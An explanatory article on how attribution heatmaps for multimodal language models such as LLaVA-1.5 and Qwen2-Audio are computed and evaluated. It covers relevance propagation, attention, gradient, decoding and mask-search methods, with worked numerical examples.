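# Do attribution maps locate the right evidence in multimodal models? How the maps are made and tested

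## Attribution maps over images and recordings

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. In an image, the parts are small square patches, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the picture. In a recording, the parts are short stretches of time, and the map is a strip along the waveform. Researchers make these maps for multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, audio or both. If a model answers "yes" to the question "Is there a tennis racket?", the map should help a user judge whether the answer came from the racket in the picture, the tennis court around it, or the wording of the question.

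### From pixels and sound to tokens

Most multimodal models have three parts. An encoder, a neural network already trained on images or sound, turns the input into a list of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the text. Its input is divided into tokens, which in text are typically words or pieces of words. Tokens that come from a patch of the image or a short stretch of audio are called perceptual tokens.

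Researchers often test LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, because its layout is simple. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. A projector then turns the image features into tokens. In the original LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes it, the projector was a single matrix $W$ that turned the features $Z$ into tokens $H = W \cdot Z$; LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. Both versions produce one token per patch, so LLaVA-1.5 has 576 perceptual tokens per image, the count that *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives. Researchers can therefore plot a score for each token directly on the grid.

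If the racket lies in the bottom left corner of a photograph and covers a block five patches wide and four high, it takes up 20 of the 576 tokens, or 3.5%. A map that spread its scores evenly would therefore still put 3.5% of the total on the racket. An object in a corner could also be lost before the image reaches the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 normally pads a picture to a square, but *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that crops it to one, which could remove a racket at the edge of a wide photograph.

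A token's place on the grid is only a rough guide to its content, because the encoder mixes information between patches. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced the tokens that overlapped an object, about 8% of the total, with an average token that carried no information about the picture. The share of cases in which the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model named the object fell from 58% to 19%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 57%. Widening the replaced area by two tokens on every side lowered it to 11%, so some of the useful information was just outside the object's outline. The test included only pictures in which painting out the object changed the model's answer. In those cases, at least, a token's position is a fair guide to where the information is.

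Newer models make it harder to match tokens to parts of an image. InternVL-3.5 merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. It can also split a large image into tiles of 256 tokens each and add a thumbnail of the whole image. The same racket then appears in both the tile tokens and the thumbnail tokens, and a map has to combine the two sets.

Models process audio in the same way, but along one dimension, time. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose audio encoder starts from that of Whisper, a speech recognition system. The model first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which records the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Thirty seconds of sound give 3,000 readings. Whisper's first layers halve that to 1,500, or 50 per second, and a pooling step then merges neighbouring pairs. The language model therefore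 receives 750 perceptual tokens for the clip, a figure that *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) confirms. Each token covers about 40 milliseconds, so a one-second dog's bark occupies 25 of them. Whisper has a fixed 30-second window and, according to *Voxtral* (2025), the report on another model with the same encoder, pads shorter clips to that length.

### Scoring one token, or a whole answer

The language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step $t$ it computes a logit, an unbounded score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

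$$p(y_t = v) = \frac{\exp(z_t[v])}{\sum_u \exp(z_t[u])}$$

The model selects a token, appends it to the text so far and repeats. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026), which introduces a method called LIME, uses $z_t^*$ for the logit of the token that the model generated. An attribution map for that token is a list of scores $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_N$, one for each of the $N$ input tokens. Allouche and Keshet compute these scores by relevance propagation, which divides the logit backwards through the layers, but the definition allows other methods.

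Two details of this definition affect how to read a heatmap. First, the list covers text tokens too, but the heatmap shows only the perceptual ones. After software rescales the colours, the brightest patch looks equally bright whether the image received most of the credit or hardly any. Second, the scores depend on which logit is chosen. If "yes" has a logit of 12 and "no" has 11, "yes" is about 2.7 times as probable, and adding five to both leaves that ratio unchanged. A patch can therefore earn a high score for raising "yes" even if it raised "no" just as much. Mapping the difference between the two logits would show which patches favoured one answer over the other.

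For a longer answer, someone has to decide what single quantity the map explains. The obvious candidate is the probability of the whole sentence, but most of a sentence has little to do with the image. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* Asked who painted a picture, LLaVA-1.5 replied that Leonardo da Vinci did. After the first piece of "Leonardo", the remaining pieces of the name follow almost automatically, and blurring the picture barely changed their probability. So Xing and colleagues compute, for each answer token $a_t$, how much the image $I$ helped compared with a fully blurred copy $\tilde{I}$, given the question $Q$:

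$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde{I}, Q)$$

They keep the tokens for which this exceeds a threshold and map the sum of their log-probabilities. The rule always leaves out the first token, on the grounds that it tends to set the sentence's structure. That seems sensible for descriptions, but in "Yes, there is a tennis racket" the first token is the answer, so a map of that token alone is better for yes/no questions.

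### Answers without support in the input

A hallucination is an answer that the image or audio contradicts or does not support, such as "yes" when asked whether there is a racket in a photograph that has none. Some of the causes lie in training. Liu and colleagues observed that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions and attributed this to a lack of such questions in its training data. They also found that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less in detailed descriptions when they raised the image resolution. They suggested that when training captions mention details too fine for a model to detect, the model learns to produce details anyway.

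Models can also answer many questions about images from the text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six standard benchmarks and found that four leading models of 2025 kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy. When asked about images that had not been supplied, the models they tested confidently described them more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, where a model adds false details to a real input. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than both the leading multimodal models and the radiologists' average.

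The audio results look similar. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight audio-language models kept 60–72% of their scores on three benchmarks when given no audio. One question asks for the source of "the moo sound", which reveals that the answer is a cow. But these ratios overstate how much the models can answer from the text, because they count lucky guesses as retained ability. On one of the three benchmarks, MMAR, Qwen2-Audio scored 46.3% with the audio and 26.0% without, where random guessing would score 25%. The text gave it almost no help, yet its ratio is still 56%. On another, MMAU, the scores were 63.9% and 38.3%, so the text did help there. The ratio in *Mirage* has the same weakness wherever the questions are multiple-choice.

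A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that reliance on text cannot be observed from the output of an ordinary run, so it compares responses with and without the image as a proxy. Asking the model does not help either, since Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one.

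Multimodal models can answer questions about an image without relying much on it. This is the main reason for wanting attribution maps, and it is also a difficulty for them. When Xing and colleagues blurred the images of MMVP, a benchmark of 300 questions about pictures that CLIP confuses, LLaVA-1.5's answer lost less than 30% of its probability in a quarter of the cases. A mapping method still returns a heatmap for those answers, though little in the image influenced them. Xing and colleagues excluded such cases before studying the maps.

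### The evidence, the map and what the model used

In the earlier example, the evidence for a "yes" lies in the 20 patches showing the racket in the corner, and a person asked to mark it would draw a box around them. The map's highest scores may fall inside that box or elsewhere. The model's output may depend on the tokens in the box, the tokens showing the court, or the words of the question. The marked evidence, the highest-scoring tokens, and the tokens the model used can therefore all differ. Researchers can observe the first two directly but have to infer the third, for instance by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

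Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what people regard as the evidence, and faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model's output depends on. The distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), whose paper on text models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two. Their notion of faithfulness is more demanding because it requires an explanation to reflect the model's reasoning process. They also want faithfulness measured by degree instead of as pass or fail.

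They also argue that human labels should not be used to test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Labels also record what the model should have done, whereas an explanation must account for its wrong answers too. With images, for example, a mapping method that ignored the model and highlighted whatever object the question named would match the annotator's box every time, even if the model's image input were disconnected.

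I̶t̶

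## Tracing an answer back to the input

A map that reflects the model has to come from the model's own computation. When LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" to the question about the racket, the run produces a vector for every token at every layer, a set of attention weights and, finally, the logits. Several methods build a map from these values without changing the picture or searching for anything, so they need little compute. Hiding one perceptual token at a time and rerunning the model would take 576 extra runs per image. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. In its memory-saving form, this version needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many tokens there are.

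### Dividing a score backwards

LRP takes the logit of the generated token and divides it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. The amount that each unit (one number in a layer's vectors) receives is its relevance. In a linear layer, the value $s_i$ of unit $i$ is a sum of contributions $c_{ji} = x_j W_{ji}$, where $x_j$ is the value of unit $j$ in the layer below and $W_{ji}$ is the weight connecting the two. The basic rule, which Allouche and Keshet set out in their appendix, divides relevance in proportion to those contributions. With $\ell$ for the number of the layer, it is:

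$$\Phi_j^{\ell} = \sum_i \frac{c_{ji}}{s_i}\,\Phi_i^{\ell+1}$$

The fraction is unit $j$'s share of unit $i$, and the outer sum collects what $j$ receives from every unit it fed. (Their main text builds the denominator from the weights $W_{kj}$ instead of $W_{ki}$, which must be a misprint, since the shares would then not add up to one.)

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, its value is 4, and a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1. If they contribute 3 and −2 instead, the value is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 3 and −2. The scores still add up to the unit's relevance, but the first input's share is 300% and the second's is −200%. The negative score means that the second input lowered the unit's value.

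The same can happen to whole groups of tokens. If the perceptual tokens have a total relevance of 3 and the text tokens −2, the sum is 1 and the perceptual tokens' share is 300%. Such a share behaves like an ordinary percentage only when the parts have the same sign.

In both examples the relevance going in equals the relevance coming out, a property called conservation:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j^{\ell} = \sum_i \Phi_i^{\ell+1}$$

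If this holds at every layer, the relevance scores of all the input tokens add up to the logit. If the logit for "yes" is 12, a racket patch with a relevance of 0.6 accounts for a twentieth of it. Attention weights and raw gradients don't add up to the logit, so they can't be read as shares of it.

Different rules can divide the relevance differently and still conserve it, though. Achtibat and colleagues also use a variant, the γ-rule, that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the total. With γ set to 1, the contributions of 3 and −2 receive scores of 1.5 and −0.5. As γ grows, the scores approach 1 and 0. Each pair adds up to 1, so a map can conserve relevance and still assign it to the wrong tokens.

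The basic rule also breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would divide into 30 and −29. The stabilised rule, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero:

$$\Phi_j^{\ell} = \sum_i \frac{c_{ji}}{s_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)}\,\Phi_i^{\ell+1}$$

An ε of 0.1 would halve the two scores to 15 and −14.5. Their sum would also halve, to 0.5, with the other half lost to the constant. A much smaller ε loses almost nothing but leaves the scores nearly as large as before.

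### Rules for the parts of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind these language models, also contain operations that are not weighted sums. The easiest to handle are activation functions that act on one number at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out the rule for these functions, which is that the relevance of the output passes unchanged to the input. It also states that early versions of LRP for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

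Attention is harder. For each token, an attention layer compares a query vector with the key vectors of that token and the ones before it. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. In matrix form, $O = AV$, where $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$. Every term in that sum is a product of a weight and a value, and it would vanish if either were zero. AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half of the term's relevance, which is where the 2 comes from in the rule for the weights:

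$$\Phi_{ji}^{\ell-1} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}^{\ell} V_{ip}^{\ell}}{2\,O_{jp}^{\ell} + \epsilon}\,\Phi_{jp}^{\ell}$$

A matching rule assigns relevance to the values, summing over $j$ instead of $p$. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a value of 4 each, which gives terms of 3 and 1. If the relevance to be shared is 4, the first token's weight and value receive 1.5 each, and the second token's receive 0.5 each.

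The half of the relevance that goes to the values reaches the tokens that supplied the content, such as the patches showing the racket. The other half goes to the queries and keys, which determined the attention weights. The word "racket" in the question can therefore receive relevance for directing attention to those patches. CP-LRP, an earlier method by Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values.

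To reach the queries and keys, relevance has to pass through the softmax. With $x_j$ for a number going in, $a_j$ for the weight coming out and $R$ for the total relevance of all the weights, the rule is:

$$\Phi_j^{\ell-1} = x_j\,(\Phi_j^{\ell} - a_j R)$$

The softmax rule comes from replacing the softmax with a linear approximation at the current input. The approximation includes a constant that belongs to no input, and the rule does not pass that constant's relevance back to the inputs. If two inputs are both 0, for example, each weight is 0.5, but all the relevance disappears because the rule multiplies by the input values. If the inputs are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and a relevance of 1 on the first weight shrinks to 0.24 on the first input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its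 output does not come from the inputs.

All three of Allouche and Keshet's formulas for transformers, including the one for normalisation below, match those in *AttnLRP*, but their account of conservation differs. They write that leaving out the constant preserves conservation. Achtibat and colleagues say that leaving it out technically violates conservation, unless the constant is counted as an extra unit with its own relevance. The example with two zeros shows that Achtibat and colleagues are right, so the scores of the input tokens need not add up to the logit.

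Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance produces worse heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues gave a language model an article about Mount Everest and asked how high climbers got in 1922. With either of two strictly conserving rules, relevance values ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. AttnLRP's values stayed between −4 and 4, and the correct token scored highest. CP-LRP was also stable, but it concentrated relevance on the start-of-text token and highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts".

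Normalisation layers divide each number in a vector by a measure of the vector's overall size. A linear approximation at the current input would leave nearly all the relevance in the constant, because scaling the whole vector up or down barely changes the output. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as fixed, so relevance passes straight through:

$$\Phi_i^{\ell-1} = \Phi_i^{\ell}$$

Allouche and Keshet apply this to the layer as a whole. Achtibat and colleagues apply it only to the division, and use the stabilised rule for the linear steps around it, such as subtracting the mean.

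Achtibat and colleagues tested the complete method by removing input tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measuring the gap between the two confidence curves. On Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85, while random relevance scores gave about zero. This is good evidence for text, but they did not test a model that combines images with language. Removal tests have since been used to rank the methods on such models too.

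### Attention weights as a map

Plotting the attention weights is much simpler. When LLaVA-1.5 produces "yes", each attention layer has already computed how much weight the last position gives to each of the 576 image tokens. Averaging these weights over the layers produces a heatmap.

One problem is that the attention weights do not depend on which answer the map is supposed to explain. The model computes them before it scores its vocabulary, so the map is the same for "yes" and "no". Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together, covers more of the network but has the same problem.

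Some tokens also attract attention regardless of content. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows this for LLaVA-1.5. In one of its pictures, the same irrelevant patches receive high weights whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Language models were already known to have such attention sinks, typically the start-of-text marker or a punctuation mark. Kang and colleagues found that the visual sinks, like that marker, have extreme values at two fixed positions (1415 and 2533) in the token's vector. They divide the larger of the two values by the root mean square of the whole vector and call the token a sink if the result is at least 20. Removing the visual sinks did not hurt the model's performance. This is possible because a token adds its weight multiplied by its value, so a large weight on a very small value adds little.

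One way to clean up an attention map is to delete the tokens that meet this criterion. It would be simpler to know in advance where the sinks will be, but researchers disagree about their origin. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) traces them to the image encoder. Typically three to five tokens per image leave the encoder with a norm (the length of the vector) above 100, while most are below 60, and the language model gives them about seven times as much attention as the rest. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports instead that the language model makes little use of the encoder's sinks and has its own, a small and consistent set of tokens that are nearly identical across images even before the first layer.

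The two papers may be describing different tokens, since *To Sink or Not to Sink* also finds that the encoder's sinks have their extreme values in different places from the language model's. *Tango* (2026), which studies another encoder, SigLIP, finds that outliers first appear when the encoder adds position information, and that some sinks stay in the same place from image to image. Subtracting an average map over many images would remove those sinks, but the others need a check on each image.

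### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the logit would change if a number in the input changed slightly. A token's score is the sum of the numbers in its vector, each multiplied by its gradient. Unlike attention, this score depends on the answer, because the logits of "yes" and "no" have different gradients.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If an attention weight is 0.99, its slope with respect to its own input is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the input looks unimportant even though removing it could change the weight completely. Gradients are also noisy in deep networks. In Achtibat and colleagues' removal test on an image classifier, gradient times input scored 0.80, while AttnLRP scored 6.19. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image, did no better than chance.

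LRP shares some of this weakness because it uses gradients to approximate each operation. On the same classifier, CP-LRP scored only 2.53 with the stabilised rule but 6.06 with the γ-rule, which reduces contributions that oppose the total. However, γ must be tuned for each model and dataset. Achtibat and colleagues saw no comparable noise in language models. This favours Allouche and Keshet's method, which traces relevance only through the language model and stops at the perceptual tokens.

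Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, uses gradients differently. It takes the features that a late layer computes for each part of the image, weights every channel by its gradient, and adds the channels up. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that this becomes very simple in a multimodal model. The logit of a word $t$ is the product of the final vector at the last position and a weight vector $w_t$ that belongs to the word, so the gradient is just $w_t$. Grad-CAM then amounts to multiplying each perceptual token's final vector $F_i$ by $w_t$ and keeping the positive part:

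$$A_i = \max(0,\; F_i \cdot w_t)$$

### Decoding image tokens into words

The product $F_i \cdot w_t$ is the logit the word would get if the model produced its next word at the position of that image patch, so the map shows which patches decode to "racket". This way of reading a model's internal vectors is called the logit lens.

Such maps tend to mark too much of the image. In Li and colleagues' example, a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, and the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), averages the maps of the earlier words, giving more weight to those most related to the current word. It scales this average to fit the current map as closely as possible, then subtracts it. Suppose the plate's patch scores 4 for "fork" and the fork's patch scores 6, while the same patches score 8 and 2 for "plate". The best-fitting scale is about 0.65.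 After subtraction, the plate's patch scores −1.2, which the method sets to zero, and the fork's scores 4.7. A filter then removes isolated bright spots.

The overlap that Li and colleagues describe as interference from earlier words must come from the image tokens' vectors, or from similar weight vectors for related words. Writing "plate" cannot have altered the map for "fork", because a token's vector in these language models depends only on the tokens before it. The image comes before the caption, so its tokens have the same vectors whatever the model writes. In LLaVA-1.5 the question also comes after the image, so the unsubtracted map for "racket" is the same whatever the user asks.

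In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues present ERCR, which builds on TAM and also addresses fragmented maps. An object usually covers several patches, and decoding each patch separately can leave bright specks with gaps between them. ERCR therefore runs the model on the image at full, three-quarter and half size, which shifts the patch boundaries, and averages the three maps. It takes about 20% longer than TAM, which reads its map from a single run.

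ERCR also subtracts a map of the earlier words, but it gives the most weight to the words *least* related to the current one, the reverse of TAM. The choice of weights hardly matters for object words. When Liang and colleagues compared the subtraction schemes on single-size maps, the overlap with the object was 27.1% with ERCR's weights, 27.4% with TAM's and 27.8% with a plain average. The choice matters more for words such as "the" and "and", which should not mark any part of the image. For these words, ERCR's weights left 91% of the image unmarked, TAM's left 68% and a plain average left 50%.

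Subtraction also removes relevant scores when two words depend on the same patches, as when the fork lies on the plate. For object words, Liang and colleagues found that their subtraction removed 83% of the scores outside the object's outline, but also 58% of those inside it.

The table compares the methods on captions that Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal model, generated for everyday photographs. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object's outline, divided by the total area they cover together.

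| Method | Overlap with the object | Image left unmarked for function words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 5.7% | 96.5% |
| Attention | 8.2% | 92.9% |
| AttnLRP | 9.9% | 52.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 21.2% | 51.9% |
| TAM | 27.4% | 68.4% |
| ERCR | 29.4% | 91.6% |

AttnLRP does badly on this test, but the test measures plausibility, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It favors decoding because most patches of a racket may decode to "racket" and so fill the object's outline, while the answer may depend on only a few of them. In that case, a map that highlighted only those few patches would be more faithful but score lower.

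The decoded vectors also play no part in the answer, because the model computes the answer's logit from the vector at the last position, and nothing passes from the perceptual tokens to that position after the final layer. A decoding map therefore shows where the model has represented something like a racket, but not whether the "yes" came from there. LRP at least addresses that question directly.

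### Why a token is not a place

Each of these maps draws a token's score at the token's position in the grid. That position is only a rough guide to what the token's vector contains, because each attention layer adds information from other tokens. If a patch of tennis court gives 30% of its attention to the racket, its new vector contains some information about the racket. If the answer depends on that information, a method that correctly credits the token will highlight the court.

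This mixing happens in both the encoder and the language model. In the encoder, CLIP, information can pass between any two patches. In the language model, it can only move forward through the sequence. LLaVA-1.5 lists the patches row by row, so a patch can pick up information from the rows above it but not from those below.

The methods differ in how much of the mixing they can undo. LRP traces the language model's mixing backwards, so a map like Allouche and Keshet's is affected only by mixing in the encoder. LRP can also continue through the encoder, but this brings back the noise and the need to tune γ. An attention map from layer 20 scores tokens that 19 layers have already mixed, and decoding from the final layer is affected by all the mixing. ERCR's averaging helps when an object straddles patch boundaries, but if the encoder copies information about the racket into the court's patches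 at all three image sizes, the court will stay bright in the average.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues' replacement test suggests that, in practice, some information ends up just outside the object. For an object the size of the racket, their margin of two tokens on every side would enlarge the area from 20 tokens to 72.

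## Searching for the image regions that change the answer

Information moves between tokens inside a model, so a token's score may reflect information from another part of the image. Changing the image avoids this problem. If blurring the racket makes LLaVA-1.5 less likely to answer "yes", the racket mattered, whichever tokens carried the information about it.

Deciding what to blur is difficult because even a picture cut into 64 regions has $2^{64}$ possible combinations. A program therefore has to search. One way is inference-time optimisation, in which the program keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a mask over a single picture by gradient steps. Xing and colleagues did this for multimodal models by adapting *iGOS++* (2020), a method for image classifiers.

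### Optimising a mask over the picture

The search needs something to put in place of the pixels it removes. Xing and colleagues use a fully blurred copy of the picture, the baseline image $\tilde{I}$. The mask $M$ holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and blends the original $I$ with the baseline:

$$B(M) = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{I}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, and 0 replaces it with the blurred one. The search looks for the mask that minimises

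$$f(B(M)) - f(B(1 - M)) + g(M)$$

where $f$ is the model's score for its answer, a sum of log-probabilities, and $g$ is a set of penalties. The first term measures deletion: it is low if the answer becomes unlikely once the mask has blurred part of the picture. The second measures insertion, using the opposite mask. It rewards the search if the parts that the first picture lost are enough to bring the answer back on their own.

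Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.9 for the intact photograph and 0.4 for the blurred one. A mask of all ones removes nothing, so the objective without penalties is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.4$, or about 0.81. If the mask is instead 0 over the racket, the probability of "yes" might fall to 0.3 for the first picture, which has a blurred racket on a sharp court. It might reach 0.8 for the second, which has a sharp racket on a blurred court. The objective drops to $\ln 0.3 - \ln 0.8$, or about −0.98, so this mask is better.

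In the equations as printed, low values of $M$ therefore mark the evidence, although Xing and colleagues describe $M$ as a heatmap that highlights important pixels. A heatmap has to plot $1 - M$ to show the evidence as bright.

The penalties are:

$$g(M) = \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t} \lVert 1 - M \rVert_2 + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{BTV}(M)$$

The default weights are 1, 0.1 and 10. The first term adds up how much of the picture the mask removes, which keeps the highlighted area small. The last term, bilateral total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, so the mask forms patches instead of scattered dots. The penalty is smaller where the picture has an edge, so the mask can stop at the racket's outline.

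The middle term steadies the search and fades as the number of steps $t$ grows. For the same total removal, it is smaller when the removal is spread out. For example, it is 1 when one pixel is removed completely, but 0.5 when four pixels are each removed by a quarter. Early on, this makes the search less likely to settle on a few spots. With the decay rate of 0.2 that Xing and colleagues chose, the term keeps 14% of its weight after ten steps and 2% after twenty. They call the technique graduated non-convexity, which means starting with an easier problem that has a single minimum and gradually restoring the hard one. Here, though, the starting problem may still have several minima, because the objective includes the model's score from the first step.

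The method also combines the gradients at points along the line from the picture to the baseline, because an ordinary gradient shows only which small change to the mask would help at the current point, so the search can get stuck. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduced the predecessor of iGOS++, which combined gradients in this way but optimised only deletion. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), adding insertion and the other changes in iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% for masks of 28 by 28 cells. On chest X-rays, the finer masks revealed that a COVID-19 classifier sometimes relied on characters printed on the image, whereas Grad-CAM had pointed only to the chest.

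Masking the image itself also suits newer models that use several encoders or split the image into tiles. Xing and colleagues apply one mask before any of that processing, so they don't have to combine the scores of tile tokens and thumbnail tokens. They rewrote the cropping code so that gradients can pass back through it to the mask.

### Choosing the words to explain

The score $f$ covers only the words that depend on the image, which Xing and colleagues select by comparing each token's log-probability with and without the blur. Suppose the model writes "The man is holding a tennis racket". If "tennis" has a probability of 0.80 with the photograph and 0.05 with the blurred copy, its log-likelihood ratio is $\ln(0.80/0.05)$, or 2.77. If "racket" has 0.98 and 0.90, its ratio is only 0.09, because the word "tennis" already makes "racket" likely. A threshold of 1 would keep "tennis" and drop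 "racket", so the map would explain only "tennis" and might reasonably highlight the court. Finding the ratios takes little compute, since one run on the blurred picture with the finished answer supplied as text gives all the probabilities. Xing and colleagues do not state the threshold they used.

They tested these choices on LLaVA-1.5 with deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score is the average of the answer's score while a program removes the highlighted pixels, most important first, and the insertion score is the average while the program restores them in the same order. A score of 0 corresponds to the baseline image and 1 to the original. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Each cell below gives the deletion score, then the insertion score, for one of three benchmarks of questions about images.

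| Variant | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| Black baseline | 0.407 / 0.644 | 0.317 / 0.805 | 0.403 / 0.837 |
| Noise baseline | 0.381 / 0.696 | 0.295 / 0.838 | 0.392 / 0.884 |
| All answer tokens | 0.403 / 0.784 | 0.286 / 0.906 | 0.409 / 0.967 |
| Keywords from a tagging program | 0.367 / 0.809 | 0.302 / 0.931 | 0.402 / 0.899 |
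| Separate deletion and insertion masks | 0.373 / 0.819 | 0.279 / 0.965 | 0.383 / 0.975 |
| No decaying term | 0.381 / 0.794 | 0.295 / 0.953 | 0.398 / 0.965 |

The baseline matters most, at least for insertion. But scoring also requires a baseline image, which may account for some of the difference. The choice of words matters less, and on MMVP an ordinary keyword tagger did equally well. Separate masks, as in the original iGOS++, were better on five of the six scores but took 19.1 seconds per sample instead of 7.4. The decaying term helped on MMVP and made almost no difference elsewhere. Increasing its weight from 0.1 to 1 made the results noticeably worse, with MMVP deletion rising to 0.514.

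### EAGLE: choosing regions without gradients

Gradient search requires access to the model's weights and a lot of memory. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced EAGLE, which needs only the probabilities of the answer's words. It cuts the picture into as many as 64 superpixels, irregular regions of similar colour, and ranks them. Write $V$ for the set of all regions and $P(S)$ for the summed probability of the $n$ tokens of interest when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The objective is:

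$$F(S) = P(S) + \big(n - P(V \setminus S)\big)$$

The first part, the insight score, is high if the chosen regions are enough to produce the answer. The second, the necessity score, is high if the model can no longer produce the answer without them.

The two scores identify different kinds of evidence. If a photograph shows two rackets, either one is enough to answer "yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?". Removing one doesn't change the answer, so each racket scores high only on insight. If the question is "Are there two rackets?", neither racket is enough alone, but removing either one changes the answer, so each scores high only on necessity. When Chen and colleagues dropped the necessity score for captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the deletion score worsened from 0.460 to 0.525. Dropping the insight score lowered the insertion score from 0.701 to 0.618.

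EAGLE's search is greedy. It tries every region on its own, keeps the one with the highest $F$, then tries every remaining region alongside it, and repeats this until all the regions are ranked. With 64 regions, there are 2,080 candidate sets. Each needs one run of the model for $S$ and another for the rest of the picture, which makes 4,160 runs. EAGLE took 258 seconds to explain a caption from LLaVA-1.5, compared with 36 for iGOS++, but used 16 GB of memory instead of 48.

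Much of this computation is avoidable. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores all the remaining regions once per phase, then rescores only the promising ones. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this cut the average number of runs from 4,169 to 1,413, while insertion fell only from 0.641 to 0.635 and deletion rose from 0.437 to 0.452. Chen and colleagues report on their project page that stopping early and searching within a sliding window gave a speedup of about 20 times. They also applied EAGLE to closed models such as GPT-5.2, which gradient methods cannot explain without access to the weights.

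The heatmap is less informative than the ranking. Under the rule in the supplement to *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, the first region scores 0, and each later region's score is the previous one minus the change in $F$ from adding that region. Suppose that, in the photograph with two rackets, "yes" is certain when a racket is visible and impossible otherwise. The first racket raises $F$ from 0 to 1, the second raises it to 2, and the background regions add nothing. As printed, the rule therefore gives the first racket 0 and both the second racket and the whole background −1, so the second racket looks no more important than the background.

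### Image or language

Chen and colleagues also use the ranking to estimate whether a word depended on the image or on language alone. Comparing the full picture with no picture can mislead, because a word's probability may rise and then fall again as regions appear. They therefore follow the probability $p_r$ while the top $r$ regions become visible, up to all $N$, and add up its height above the lowest point:

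$$I = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \big(p_r - \min_j p_j\big)$$

A word that language alone determines should have a flat curve and a score near zero. The supplement instead adds up the distance below the *highest* point, and the two formulas can give different scores. With four regions, a word whose probability goes 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 scores 2.4 by the first formula and 0.8 by the second. A word whose probability goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 scores 0.8 by the first and 2.4 by the second.

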